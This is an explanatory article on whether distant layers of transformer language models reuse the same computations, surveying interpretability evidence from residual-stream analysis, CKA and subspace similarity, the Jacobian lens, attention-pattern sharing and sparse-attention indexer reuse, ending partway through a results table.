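# Do distant layers of a transformer reuse the same computations?

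## What it would mean for two layers to do the same computation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-3 has 96. The layers of a standard transformer share one design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nothing in the architecture makes layer 40 do what layer 10 does. Training could still lead two distant layers to perform nearly the same operation. Whether it does matters to anyone who wants to shorten a model or use what they have learned about one layer to understand others.

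Much of the evidence that seems relevant to whether distant layers reuse computations is actually about information persisting from layer to layer, or later layers using the results of earlier ones. Distinguishing these from reuse requires some detail about what happens inside a layer.

### Inside a layer

Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward sublayer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. If xₗ is the vector at some position as it enters layer l, aₗ the output of attention there and mₗ the output of the MLP, then

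xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Counting layers from zero, the stream that enters layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that layers 0 to 19 have added:

x₂₀ = x₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₁₉ + m₁₉)

An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at the current position by one matrix to get a "query" and the stream at each earlier position by another to get a "key". Each earlier position gets a score for how well its key matches the query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then computes a "value" vector from each position, averages these vectors using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream.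 Separate matrices therefore determine which positions a head draws from and what it copies from them. The MLP is simpler. It applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), then a second matrix. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier work that treats MLPs as memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the information associated with it.

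A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and writes to the stream by adding an output to it. Because the stream is a sum, layer 20 can read what layer 5 wrote directly. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection with "virtual weights", the product of the early component's output matrix and the late component's input matrix. The product describes how strongly the late component responds to what the early one writes, however many layers separate them. Composition scores summarize such products as single numbers. What an early component writes can change where a later attention head attends, through the head's query or key, or what information the head moves, through its value. A circuit is a set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour.

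A layer's output stays in the stream unless another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, which would make sense given how crowded the stream is. By their count, the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that the stream vector in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly in length with depth. Each sublayer rescales the stream before reading it, so an early write of fixed size makes up a shrinking share of what later layers receive.

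Some newer architectures replace the plain sum with more complex connections. *DepthBench* (2026) compared two such designs, hyper-connections and attention residuals, with the standard one and found that internal states change much less smoothly from layer to layer in the newer designs. Results about ordinary residual streams may not apply to these designs.

### No way back down

A head at layer 20 can use what the lower layers have computed at the current and earlier positions, but layer 5 cannot directly use layer 20's output, even at earlier positions where that output already exists. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) set out to remove this limitation. Deep results reach shallow layers only through the token that the model outputs, which becomes the next input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with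 Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) quantifies how little information this route can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits per step. Both papers, along with *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), propose architectures that let more information pass from deep layers to shallow ones.

The main reason to expect duplicated operations is that a standard transformer cannot call layer 5 again from layer 20, as a programmer could call a function. Suppose layer 5 holds the weights that turn a person's name into facts about that person, but the name only emerges at layer 20, as the answer to an earlier part of the question. Unless the model can work out the name earlier, it needs a second copy of the lookup above layer 20 to answer correctly. How often training produces that copy is an empirical question.

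### Three accounts of depth

One account treats a transformer as a pipeline in which each layer performs the next step on the previous layer's output. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar pattern in BERT, an early transformer from Google. They trained small classifiers to extract grammatical information from the model's internal states. Moving up the layers, parts of speech became readable first, followed by phrase structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held on average, with exceptions. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers labelled Toronto a city at the lower layers and a sports team higher up, after its role in the sentence had become readable. Either a later layer repeated the computation that categorizes the name, or it corrected the first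 answer by other means. Classifiers of this kind can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they detect what information is present but not which operation put it there. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) later found that information about parts of speech is more spread out over the layers than the peak in the classifiers' accuracy suggests.

The refinement account comes from image recognition. By 2016 researchers had found that they could delete almost any single layer from a trained residual network, or shuffle some of its layers, with little loss of accuracy. That would be surprising if every layer built a new kind of representation from the previous one. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive layers within a group improve their estimates of the same features. If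 Aᵢ is the value that the layers are estimating for feature i, and aᵢᵏ is the estimate after layer k, their condition is that the expected error, E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ], is zero at every layer in the group, while the spread of the errors narrows. In a 50-layer image network, they found that the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups of layers and that the spread narrowed. For language models, *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) similarly treats depth as the number of refinement steps that the model applies to one shared state.

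Two layers can refine the same estimate without repeating a computation, because they may improve it by quite different operations, as a spelling check and a fact check both improve the same essay. A similar problem arises when a model stretches one algorithm over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data and compared them with an idealised seven-step algorithm. Models with more layers than steps spread the same algorithm over all their layers. If one step takes up three layers, each may do a different third of it. Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper models compose new features or "merely spread the same kinds of computation out over more layers", and lean towards the second answer. Even that answer would leave open whether any two layers apply the same function.

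The stages account falls between the other two. Greff and colleagues already allowed for jumps from one group of layers to the next, with refinement inside each group. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, hypothesise four stages in language models: assembling tokens into words and names, building up features from context, turning the features into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final choice. They call the boundaries fuzzy and the scheme tentative. The number of stages is also unsettled. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises a three-stage version consisting of mixing, compression and refinement.

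The accounts make different predictions about distant layers, such as layers 5 and 20 of a 30-layer model. If the model is a strict pipeline, the two layers do unrelated work. Under the strongest version of refinement, they could do nearly the same thing. Under the stages account, their similarity depends on whether a stage boundary falls between them, as it would in most versions of that account. For adjacent layers such as 19 and 20, refinement and stages mostly predict the same degree of similarity.

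### One name, two depths

When a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the MLPs around layer 5 add a vector representing the basketball player to the residual stream at the token "Jordan". The player is represented again at layer 20, which can happen in several ways.

The simplest is persistence, where the vector from layer 5 is still there because nothing has removed it. If P is the projection onto the directions that carry the player's identity, persistence from layer 5 to layer 20 means that P x₂₀ ≈ P x₆ and that layers 6 to 19 each add roughly nothing along those directions. Finding the name at both depths isn't enough, because one layer could erase the vector and another write it back. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that for frequent names, the middle-layer state at the last token of the name is sufficient to regenerate the whole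 name. This shows that the name is present at one depth, but not whether it persisted from an earlier layer or was rewritten. A test of persistence would subtract layer 5's write and check that the name disappears from the stream at layer 20. It would also check that the layers between do not rewrite the name in an ordinary run.

Communication requires that some component at layer 20 actually uses what layer 5 wrote. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give an exact form of this. Let gᵢ(h) be everything that layer i would add to the stream on input h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j,

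δᵢⱼ(h) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

is the part of layer j's output that depends on layer i having written first. If it is zero, the two layers merely stand one above the other. For layers with others between them, Csordás and colleagues subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, keep the rest of that input as it was, and measure how much the later layer's output changes. In Llama 3.1 70B some of the strongly interacting pairs are far apart.

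Models handle names in roughly this way. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, with 48 and 28 layers, on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLPs add associated facts to the representation of the name's last token, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the one needed to complete the prompt. When they stopped the final position from attending to the name across a run of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies individual heads that extract facts in this way. One at layer 21 usually extracts an athlete's sport, and one at layer 22 attends strongly to basketball players and extracts only basketball.

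Functional reuse is the case in which layer 20 looks the name up afresh, with an operation approximately the same as the one at layer 5. Stated exactly, for layers s and t there are fixed translations P and Q such that

gₜ(P h) ≈ Q gₛ(h)

for every input h in some stated range. (P is now a translation between layers, where before it was a projection.) The translations are there because two layers may hold the same information along different directions of the stream. They have to be simple, linear maps for instance, since with flexible enough translations any layer would match any other. The range matters as well: agreement on the names of athletes says little about the rest of what the layers do. The definition applies equally to parts of layers, and a single pair of matching heads is probably more likely than a matching pair of whole layers.

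Reuse is harder to demonstrate than communication. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, separates measures that compare networks' internal activations from measures that compare their outputs. Testing for reuse requires comparing the two layers' outputs on the same input, which an experimenter has to supply because layers 5 and 20 never receive the same input in an ordinary run. One could give layer 20 the (translated) state that layer 5 normally gets and check whether it produces the same player, or replace layer 20's weights with layer 5's and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Blocking layer 5's result is a simpler test. If the player still appears at layer 20, something above layer 5 can do the lookup. But it may be a backup that contributes nothing in an ordinary run, or it may reach the answer by a different operation.

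Real cases fall between the definitions. Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract a fact often encode the link between subject and fact in their own weights. So an early MLP may link Jordan with basketball, and a head many layers later may hold the same link. Their experiments track where information moves, so they can't determine whether the head does a second lookup or reads out what the MLP supplied. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides another candidate, from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. The researchers let the model attend to a name in the prompt only within a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers, then checked whether it could repeat the name. It always failed when the window was in the lower half of the model. Success came from two separate groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while layers around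 24 contributed little. The same communication therefore happens in both groups, since they read the same name for the same purpose. This makes reuse plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare what the two groups do with the name after reading it.

The limiting case is tied weights, where layers 5 and 20 use the same matrices. The equation then holds exactly for every input, with no translation. Looped models are built this way, and *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) also tries a near-tied version in which each pass adds its own small correction to the shared weights. Even with identical weights, the two layers can have different effects, because the residual stream contains more at layer 20 than at layer 5 and a head may attend to different positions as a result. Two layers can also compute the same function with different weights. For example, reordering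 an MLP's neurons, along with the matching rows and columns of its two matrices, changes the matrices but not the output.

### Why neighbours do not settle it

Neighbouring states can look almost identical even when no layer repeats anything. Suppose every update has the same length as the original token vector and is at right angles to it and to every other update. The stream entering layer 19 is then a sum of 20 such vectors and the stream entering layer 20 a sum of 21, so the cosine between them is √(20/21), about 0.98. Between layers 5 and 20 it is √(6/21), about 0.53. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) derives a related result for a measure of how many distinct states a stream passes through. With completely dissimilar updates, a model of L layers scores 2L/(L+1), which stays below 2 at any depth.

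Results for adjacent layers also can't be chained together to show how much distant layers share. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked features, directions in the stream that stand for some interpretable property, between adjacent layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Past the first few layers, 60 to 70% of the features persisted at each step. That rate is consistent with about 1% of the original features surviving ten such steps, if the losses are random each time, or with most of them surviving, if the same unstable minority turns over at every step.

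Many of the most careful experiments focus on adjacent layers. Lad and colleagues swap only adjacent layers, and Kim and Lim measure mainly runs of adjacent ones, which they say leaves coordination between distant layers "largely unmeasured". Distant layers also receive very different inputs, so two copies of one operation would normally produce different outputs. Low similarity between the outputs of layers 5 and 20 is therefore weak evidence that they compute different functions.

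## Similar internal states across layers

States many layers apart, like neighbouring states, can look alike even when the layers do unrelated things, if the stream vector is long compared with the updates. Suppose a stream vector of length 100 passes through ten layers, and each layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to the starting vector and to every other update, so no two layers do the same thing. The final vector has length √(100² + 10 × 10²), or about 104.9, so the cosine between the starting and final vectors is 100/104.9, or about 0.95.

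Suppose instead that all ten layers write the same update. Ten steps of length 10 in one direction add up to 100, so the state's final length is about 141 and its cosine with the starting state falls to 0.71. Ten layers that repeat each other exactly would therefore leave the state less similar to its starting point than ten layers whose updates are at right angles to each other. Updates nearly at right angles are plausible, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

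The simplest comparison across depth calculates the cosine between one token's vectors at two layers. The main problem is that each vector is a running total, so the two share whatever the earlier layers added. Comparing only what each layer adds helps only partly, because a layer computes its update from the stream, and the streams entering two layers are correlated. Min and Wang (2025) point out in *DOCS* that two layers with quite different weights can therefore produce correlated outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found much the same pattern of similarity across layers in the MLPs' inputs as in their outputs. They therefore compared the weights directly, an approach covered in its own section below.

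### Comparing arrangements

Cosine similarity can also understate how similar two layers are. If a later layer holds the same information along different directions of the residual stream, the cosine may be near zero even though only the coordinates have changed. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, avoids this by comparing how each layer arranges a whole set of inputs.

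The procedure starts by running n inputs through the model and stacking their states at one layer into a matrix X, with one row per input, and their states at another layer into a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of the measure is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between two n × n tables, each listing the dot products between every pair of inputs at one layer. If one layer's states are a rotated and uniformly rescaled version of the other's, the tables match up to scale and CKA is 1.

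CKA has the same problem when the starting vector is long. In the example above, the starting vector contributes 10,000 to the squared length of the final vector, and the ten updates contribute 1,000. If the updates at every token are at right angles to all the starting vectors, and their table of dot products is a tenth the size of the starting vectors' table, CKA stays above 0.99, which is even higher than the cosine.

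Researchers usually calculate such a score for every pair of layers and display the results as a square matrix. In many networks the matrix contains bright square blocks, in which every layer of a long run resembles every other. If similarity simply faded with distance, the matrix would show a bright band along the diagonal instead. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith described such blocks in wide and deep image networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021). They found that the blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training set, and that the layers in a block preserve and pass on a single dominant direction of variation. The following year they traced that direction to small groups of images that share a simple property, such as background colour.

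In those networks, a block mostly reflects one strong signal that stays in the stream and outweighs whatever else the layers do. The block-recurrent hypothesis, which a later section covers, is the much stronger proposal that a few repeated layers could replace each block.

### Neighbours that change with depth

Another way to compare layers is to check only which inputs have similar vectors. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. After each layer, they recorded the vector at each text's last token and found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. The score for a pair of layers is the average share of these ten neighbours that the two layers have in common. Neighbours chosen at random would give a score of about 0.5%.

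One of the texts introduced a training series for ice climbers. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours, many of which end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. By layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours had changed, and six of the new ones were also among the text's nearest neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

The same pattern held for every pair of the 24 models. Layers at roughly the same fraction of the total depth agreed more than other pairs of layers did, even in a statistical test that allowed for nearby layers resembling one another. Agreement was about as strong in the middle of the models as at either end. So the way a model arranges its inputs changes with depth, and these changes are unlikely to be noise, because separately trained models go through similar ones.

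That is some evidence against distant layers having the same format, but little evidence about whether they perform the same operation. The Twitter example suggests that a single prominent feature can determine which texts are neighbours, so a layer that writes one strong new feature could change all ten neighbours while everything already in the stream persists. Two layers that perform the same operation could also produce different neighbours because their inputs differ.

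The comparison between Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, which has 32, is more suggestive. Roughly the first 15 to 20 layers correspond almost one to one. After that, a long run of middle layers in the larger model corresponds to a short run in the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble one another fairly closely. This fits the view, towards which Csordás and colleagues leaned, that extra depth mostly spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the middle layers do abstract, somewhat optional work that a smaller model can compress. The larger model's extra layers could also be doing additional work that leaves the neighbours mostly unchanged.

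The results also depend on the inputs. Corresponding depths still matched, but only weakly, when one model received English passages from books and the other received German translations of them. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that contained instructions.

### A subspace shared by half the model

Whole-state comparisons can miss a smaller part of the state that stays the same. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a part while models worked out words from descriptions. Each prompt contained up to 48 descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The concepts came from a database of 1,854 nameable objects. With 24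 examples, Llama 3.1 70B produced exactly the right word 88% of the time.

At each layer, the researchers found the directions that account for 95% of the variation among the concepts. They then measured how much the subspaces these directions span overlap between layers, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Overlap was low up to about layers 36 to 40 and consistently high among the layers above, so the matrix of overlaps between layers has a block of high values that covers about half of the model.

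Some of that block could be an artefact, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance and the number of directions needed to reach 95% rises sharply at the same depth. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d on this scale. The model's stream has 8,192 dimensions and there are at most 1,854 concepts, so the chance overlap is at most about 0.23, which is too little to explain the whole block.

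To isolate what the upper layers share, Xu and colleagues used generalised canonical correlation analysis. If Xₗ holds the states at layer l, the method finds a common arrangement G and a separate linear map Wₗ for each layer that minimise

Σₗ ‖G − XₗWₗ‖², subject to GᵀG = I

Each layer has its own map, so layers can match in how the concepts relate to one another even if they store those relations along different directions. From the middle layers upwards, this match was almost perfect. The maps changed gradually with depth and were most alike in adjacent layers. Layers 45 and 75 therefore hold nearly the same arrangement of concepts along somewhat different directions.

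A method that looks for shared structure will tend to find some, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs favours linear patterns that account for much of the variation. Their interventions are better evidence that the subspace matters. In one experiment they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, then replaced only the part of the state inside the subspace with the same part from an intact prompt. Around layer 40, this reversed 91% of the drop in the correct word's log-probability. When they corrupted the final description instead, recovery reached 98% around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Using random subspaces of the same size led to much less recovery.

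Deleting the subspace at a single layer did less damage than one might expect from these figures. At the worst-affected layers, around 44–45 and 77–78, the log-probability of the right word fell by somewhat more than 1, to less than 40% of its former probability. The information evidently has other routes to the output. Keeping only the subspace preserved most of the performance, except in the final layers. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

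### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) study the company's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary and at every layer, the lens finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

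The lens starts from a small nudge to the stream at layer l and position t. The nudge changes the final layer's vector at that position and at later ones, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes those changes to a first approximation. On one prompt, it mixes the model's general tendencies with whatever the prompt happens to require. The researchers therefore average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

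Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], for t′ ≥ t

The model's unembedding matrix U turns final-layer vectors into a score for each token, so each row of U Jₗ is a direction at layer l that corresponds to one token. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by Jₗ, normalises the result and applies U, which gives a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to middle-layer states. This amounts to setting Jₗ to the identity matrix, which assumes that every layer uses the final layer's coordinates.

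For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the part orthogonal to both unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer for the substituted concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

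A single swap of "France" for "China" also changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But results varied widely by subject. The expected answer came first in 42 of 48 swaps between countries, and in none of the 48 swaps between number words at normal strength.

The researchers compared layers by calculating CKA on their lens directions. The resulting matrix has three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch from about 38% to 92% of its depth, which they call the workspace, and the last few layers. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the researchers sampled only 25 evenly spaced layers, and in some models the transitions are gradual.

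Another of the study's measurements shows that the directions used by the workspace layers rotate with depth, a change that CKA ignores. It compares the Jacobian lens directions with those of the logit lens, which gives each token one fixed direction at all depths. The two sets are nearly at right angles at the start of the workspace, but the average cosine between them rises to around 0.7 about 20% of the model's depth later. For a token that follows these averages, geometry limits the cosine between its Jacobian lens directions at the two depths to about 0.71. The layers share the arrangement of the directions more than the directions themselves, much as in Xu and colleagues' subspace.

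Some of the similarity between lens directions is also built in. Every layer's directions come from the same matrix U, and because the residual stream is a plain sum, each layer's Jacobian includes an identity matrix. Neighbouring layers would therefore resemble each other even if they did unrelated things. But an experiment that doesn't use the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers fed models a blend of two country names' token vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers the state shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the depth upwards it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

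*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests that many layers keep a common format because it is efficient. Many circuits can produce the concept of basketball and many can use it, so it helps for each layer to have one consistent direction for it, just as it helps programmers to agree on an interface. The weights are consistent with this explanation. In the workspace, an MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to lens directions as to random ones, but it responds to the output directions of individual neurons about as strongly as to random ones. The reviewer's replication on Qwen3.6-27B gave less clear-cut results than the original. On some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, which makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the intermediate concept to compute the answer.

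A few dozen of these directions can describe at most 10% of the variation in the stream, so whole-state similarity mostly measures everything else. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares whole-state similarity with the survival of one concept, "Italy", on a prompt that asks for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid used an average Jacobian to carry a middle-layer state up 39 layers. The whole-state cosine was only 0.19, but "Italy" survived. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times, they carried a state from the second loop to the third. The cosine was higher, at 0.31 to 0.45, but "Italy" was lost, even though the model represents it in both loops. This is only one prompt, but it shows that whole-state similarity is a poor guide to whether a particular concept has persisted in place.

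### One format, several operations

Both studies contain evidence that layers with a common format perform different computations. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the attention heads that matter for using the examples are mainly in layers 17 to 40. Below layer 38, these heads attend mostly to the examples, and above about layer 40 they attend to the new description and the end of the prompt. They conclude that the earlier layers build the subspace and the later ones use it. If so, the upper layers are highly similar because information persists and passes between them.

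Gurnee and colleagues found that the lower and upper parts of the workspace differ in function. They gave Claude sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the lower part barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly say France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the direction in the upper part made the model less likely to say France under both instructions. This suggests that the model uses the concept in the lower layers to avoid the word and in the upper layers to say it.

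Reuse is at least plausible in arithmetic. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens readout in Opus 4.5 shows 21 ranking first, then 42 in somewhat later layers, and 49 only in the final layers. The model seems to add, multiply and add again at three depths, with the results in one format. The two additions could be copies of one operation or use unrelated machinery. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* stresses that the lens reads results and does not trace how the model computes them, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

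Similar states can establish that two layers share a format, but not that they perform the same operation. A layer that writes "France" and a much later one that turns "France" into "Paris" could have states just as similar as those of two layers that both look up capitals. A shared format is still useful in the search for a shared operation, because any test for functional reuse needs simple translations between the two layers' coordinates. Maps such as Xu and colleagues' Wₗ are candidates for these translations.

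## Attention patterns that recur at different depths

Attention patterns at different layers can be compared directly, without translating between the layers' coordinates, because token positions are the same at every depth. If a head at layer 5 and a head at layer 20 both read mainly from the word "Jordan", their patterns show it. But two heads with the same pattern can add unrelated vectors to the residual stream, either because their value and output matrices differ or because the stream at "Jordan" has changed between the two layers.

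### Comparing patterns and matching heads

Because a head's attention weights at any position sum to one, researchers can compare two patterns as they would two probability distributions. The simplest measure is the amount of weight that both patterns place on the same tokens. If pₛ and qₛ are the weights that the two heads give to token s, this is

1 − ½ Σₛ |pₛ − qₛ|

which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no token in common. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures difference instead. If m is the average of p and q,

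JS(p, q) = ½ Σₛ pₛ ln(pₛ / mₛ) + ½ Σₛ qₛ ln(qₛ / mₛ)

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and about 0.69 for patterns with no token in common. If one head splits its attention 90% to 10% between two tokens and another splits it 65% to 35% between the same two tokens, they share 75% of their weight and their divergence is about 0.05.

Overlap, a cruder measure, is the share of each layer's k most-attended tokens that the two layers have in common, ignoring the attention weights. Two random selections of k tokens from n overlap by k/n on average, so the same overlap is much stronger evidence of similarity in a long text than in a short one.

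All of these measures need a rule for pairing heads. A layer sums its heads' outputs, so renumbering the heads along with their weights changes nothing, and head 3 of one layer has no special relation to head 3 of another. One option is to average the patterns of all the heads in each layer, but this can make different layers look alike. For example, a layer with one head attending to the first token and one to the previous token has the same average as a layer in which both heads split their attention evenly between those tokens. The alternative is to match each head with the most similar head in the other layer, but the best match improves by chance alone when there are more heads to choose from.

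Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, looked for heads with similar attention patterns in different layers of two BERT models and an image transformer. They ran 10,000 examples through each model and matched each head with the one most similar to it on average, so its match was the same for every input. In the 24-layer BERT, the best-matched head in a layer shared about 80% of its attention weight with a head in the layer before. Even the fifth-worst-matched of the 16 heads shared about 60%.

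Attention patterns also showed considerable similarity between layers further apart, although less than between neighbours. But the comparison reports only the most similar pair of heads for each pair of layers. In the 24-layer model, each pair of layers has 256 pairs of heads, so one attention pattern common to many layers is enough to produce a high score.

The similarity comes from training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that when two heads have independent random weights, the expected squared difference between their scores is twice the expected square of either score, as it would be for unrelated quantities. They also trained one six-layer model on Wikipedia and another on random data. The Wikipedia model's layers were more alike, whether they were compared on Wikipedia or on random data.

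In "reuse transformers", some heads copy their attention weights from the layer before but keep their own value matrices. In one version, every head in a run of layers copies, so the whole run uses the patterns calculated at layer 1. These models matched or outperformed standard ones on translation, language-understanding and image benchmarks. Distant layers can therefore work with a single pattern when the architecture forces them to, but standard models may not learn to do this by themselves.

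### Alike on average, less alike head by head

In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using everyday-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. When they averaged the heads in each layer, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was around 0.05 for most pairs of layers, including distant ones, and lower for neighbours. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer differed from the others on both sets of questions.

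The researchers compared individual heads only between adjacent layers, and found them less alike. Heads with the same number had a divergence of about 0.2, no lower than for randomly paired heads. Pairing each head with its most similar counterpart brought the divergence below 0.1 in most layers. The low figures for distant layers describe averages, so they could hide large differences between heads.

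Mu and colleagues also examined where in the calculation this similarity appears. The queries, keys and values of adjacent layers differed considerably. Similarity rose sharply once the model combined queries and keys into attention weights, then fell again when it applied those weights to the values. They conclude that layers with similar patterns still play different roles.

That conclusion is plausible, but this measurement is weak evidence for it. Attention scores depend only on the dot products between queries and keys, so applying the same rotation to both changes the vectors but not the attention pattern. Position encoding rules out some of these rotations in the four models, but not all. Values can also be rotated without changing the attention output, because the output matrix can undo the rotation. Low cosine similarity may therefore reflect only a difference in coordinates, as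 with whole states.

Another experiment replaced a layer's attention weights with those of the layer before, without matching the heads. This made performance collapse in the lower layers of Llama 3 8B but did little harm in the upper layers. Completely uniform attention in the upper layers also did little harm, so the result doesn't show that these layers duplicate one another's patterns. They may simply matter less, particularly for easy questions. To keep 90% of its performance, the model needed accurate weights only in the shallow layers for the everyday questions, but in most layers for the mathematics problems.

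Mu and colleagues' method for sharing attention, LiSA, uses a small network to rearrange the previous layer's heads and a low-rank correction to reduce the remaining differences. With both, they replaced the standard attention calculation in 53 to 84% of layers while maintaining accuracy on 13 benchmarks. The correction is needed because, in sensitive layers, copied attention weights alone are not close enough to the layer's own.

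### One selection of tokens for several layers

Interest in these similarities grew with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 use to process long texts. In each layer, a small module called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Developers train the indexer to predict the layer's attention summed over all heads, so the selected tokens are roughly the ones that receive the most attention across the whole layer.

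The indexer scores every token at every layer, which is slow. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it took 90% of a layer's running time for texts of about a million tokens. If a later layer would choose nearly the same tokens as an earlier one, it can skip its own indexer and reuse the earlier selection.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens selected by every pair of layers in a 47-layer model on texts of 200,000 tokens. Adjacent layers shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens. Some longer runs of layers also agreed closely, the longest from layer 17 to layer 30, so layers up to 13 apart selected many of the same tokens. This is the clearest sign in this literature that non-adjacent layers attend to the same tokens. The earliest and latest layers shared at most 40%, which is still far above the 1% or so expected by chance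 near the end of such a text, but most of their selected tokens differed.

Bai and colleagues then removed indexers and let each layer without one use the most recent selection. The table gives the average scores on five long-context benchmarks. In the evenly spaced versions, the distance between a selection and the last layer to use it is fixed. For the search, they instead removed indexers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least harmed the model's predictions. The retrained versions come from a separate training run with its own baseline.

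| Layers with their own indexer | Furthest reuse when evenly spaced | Evenly spaced | Chosen by search | Evenly spaced, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 layer | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 1 in 4 | 3 layers | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| 1 in 8 | 7 layers | 35.3 | 46.1 | – |

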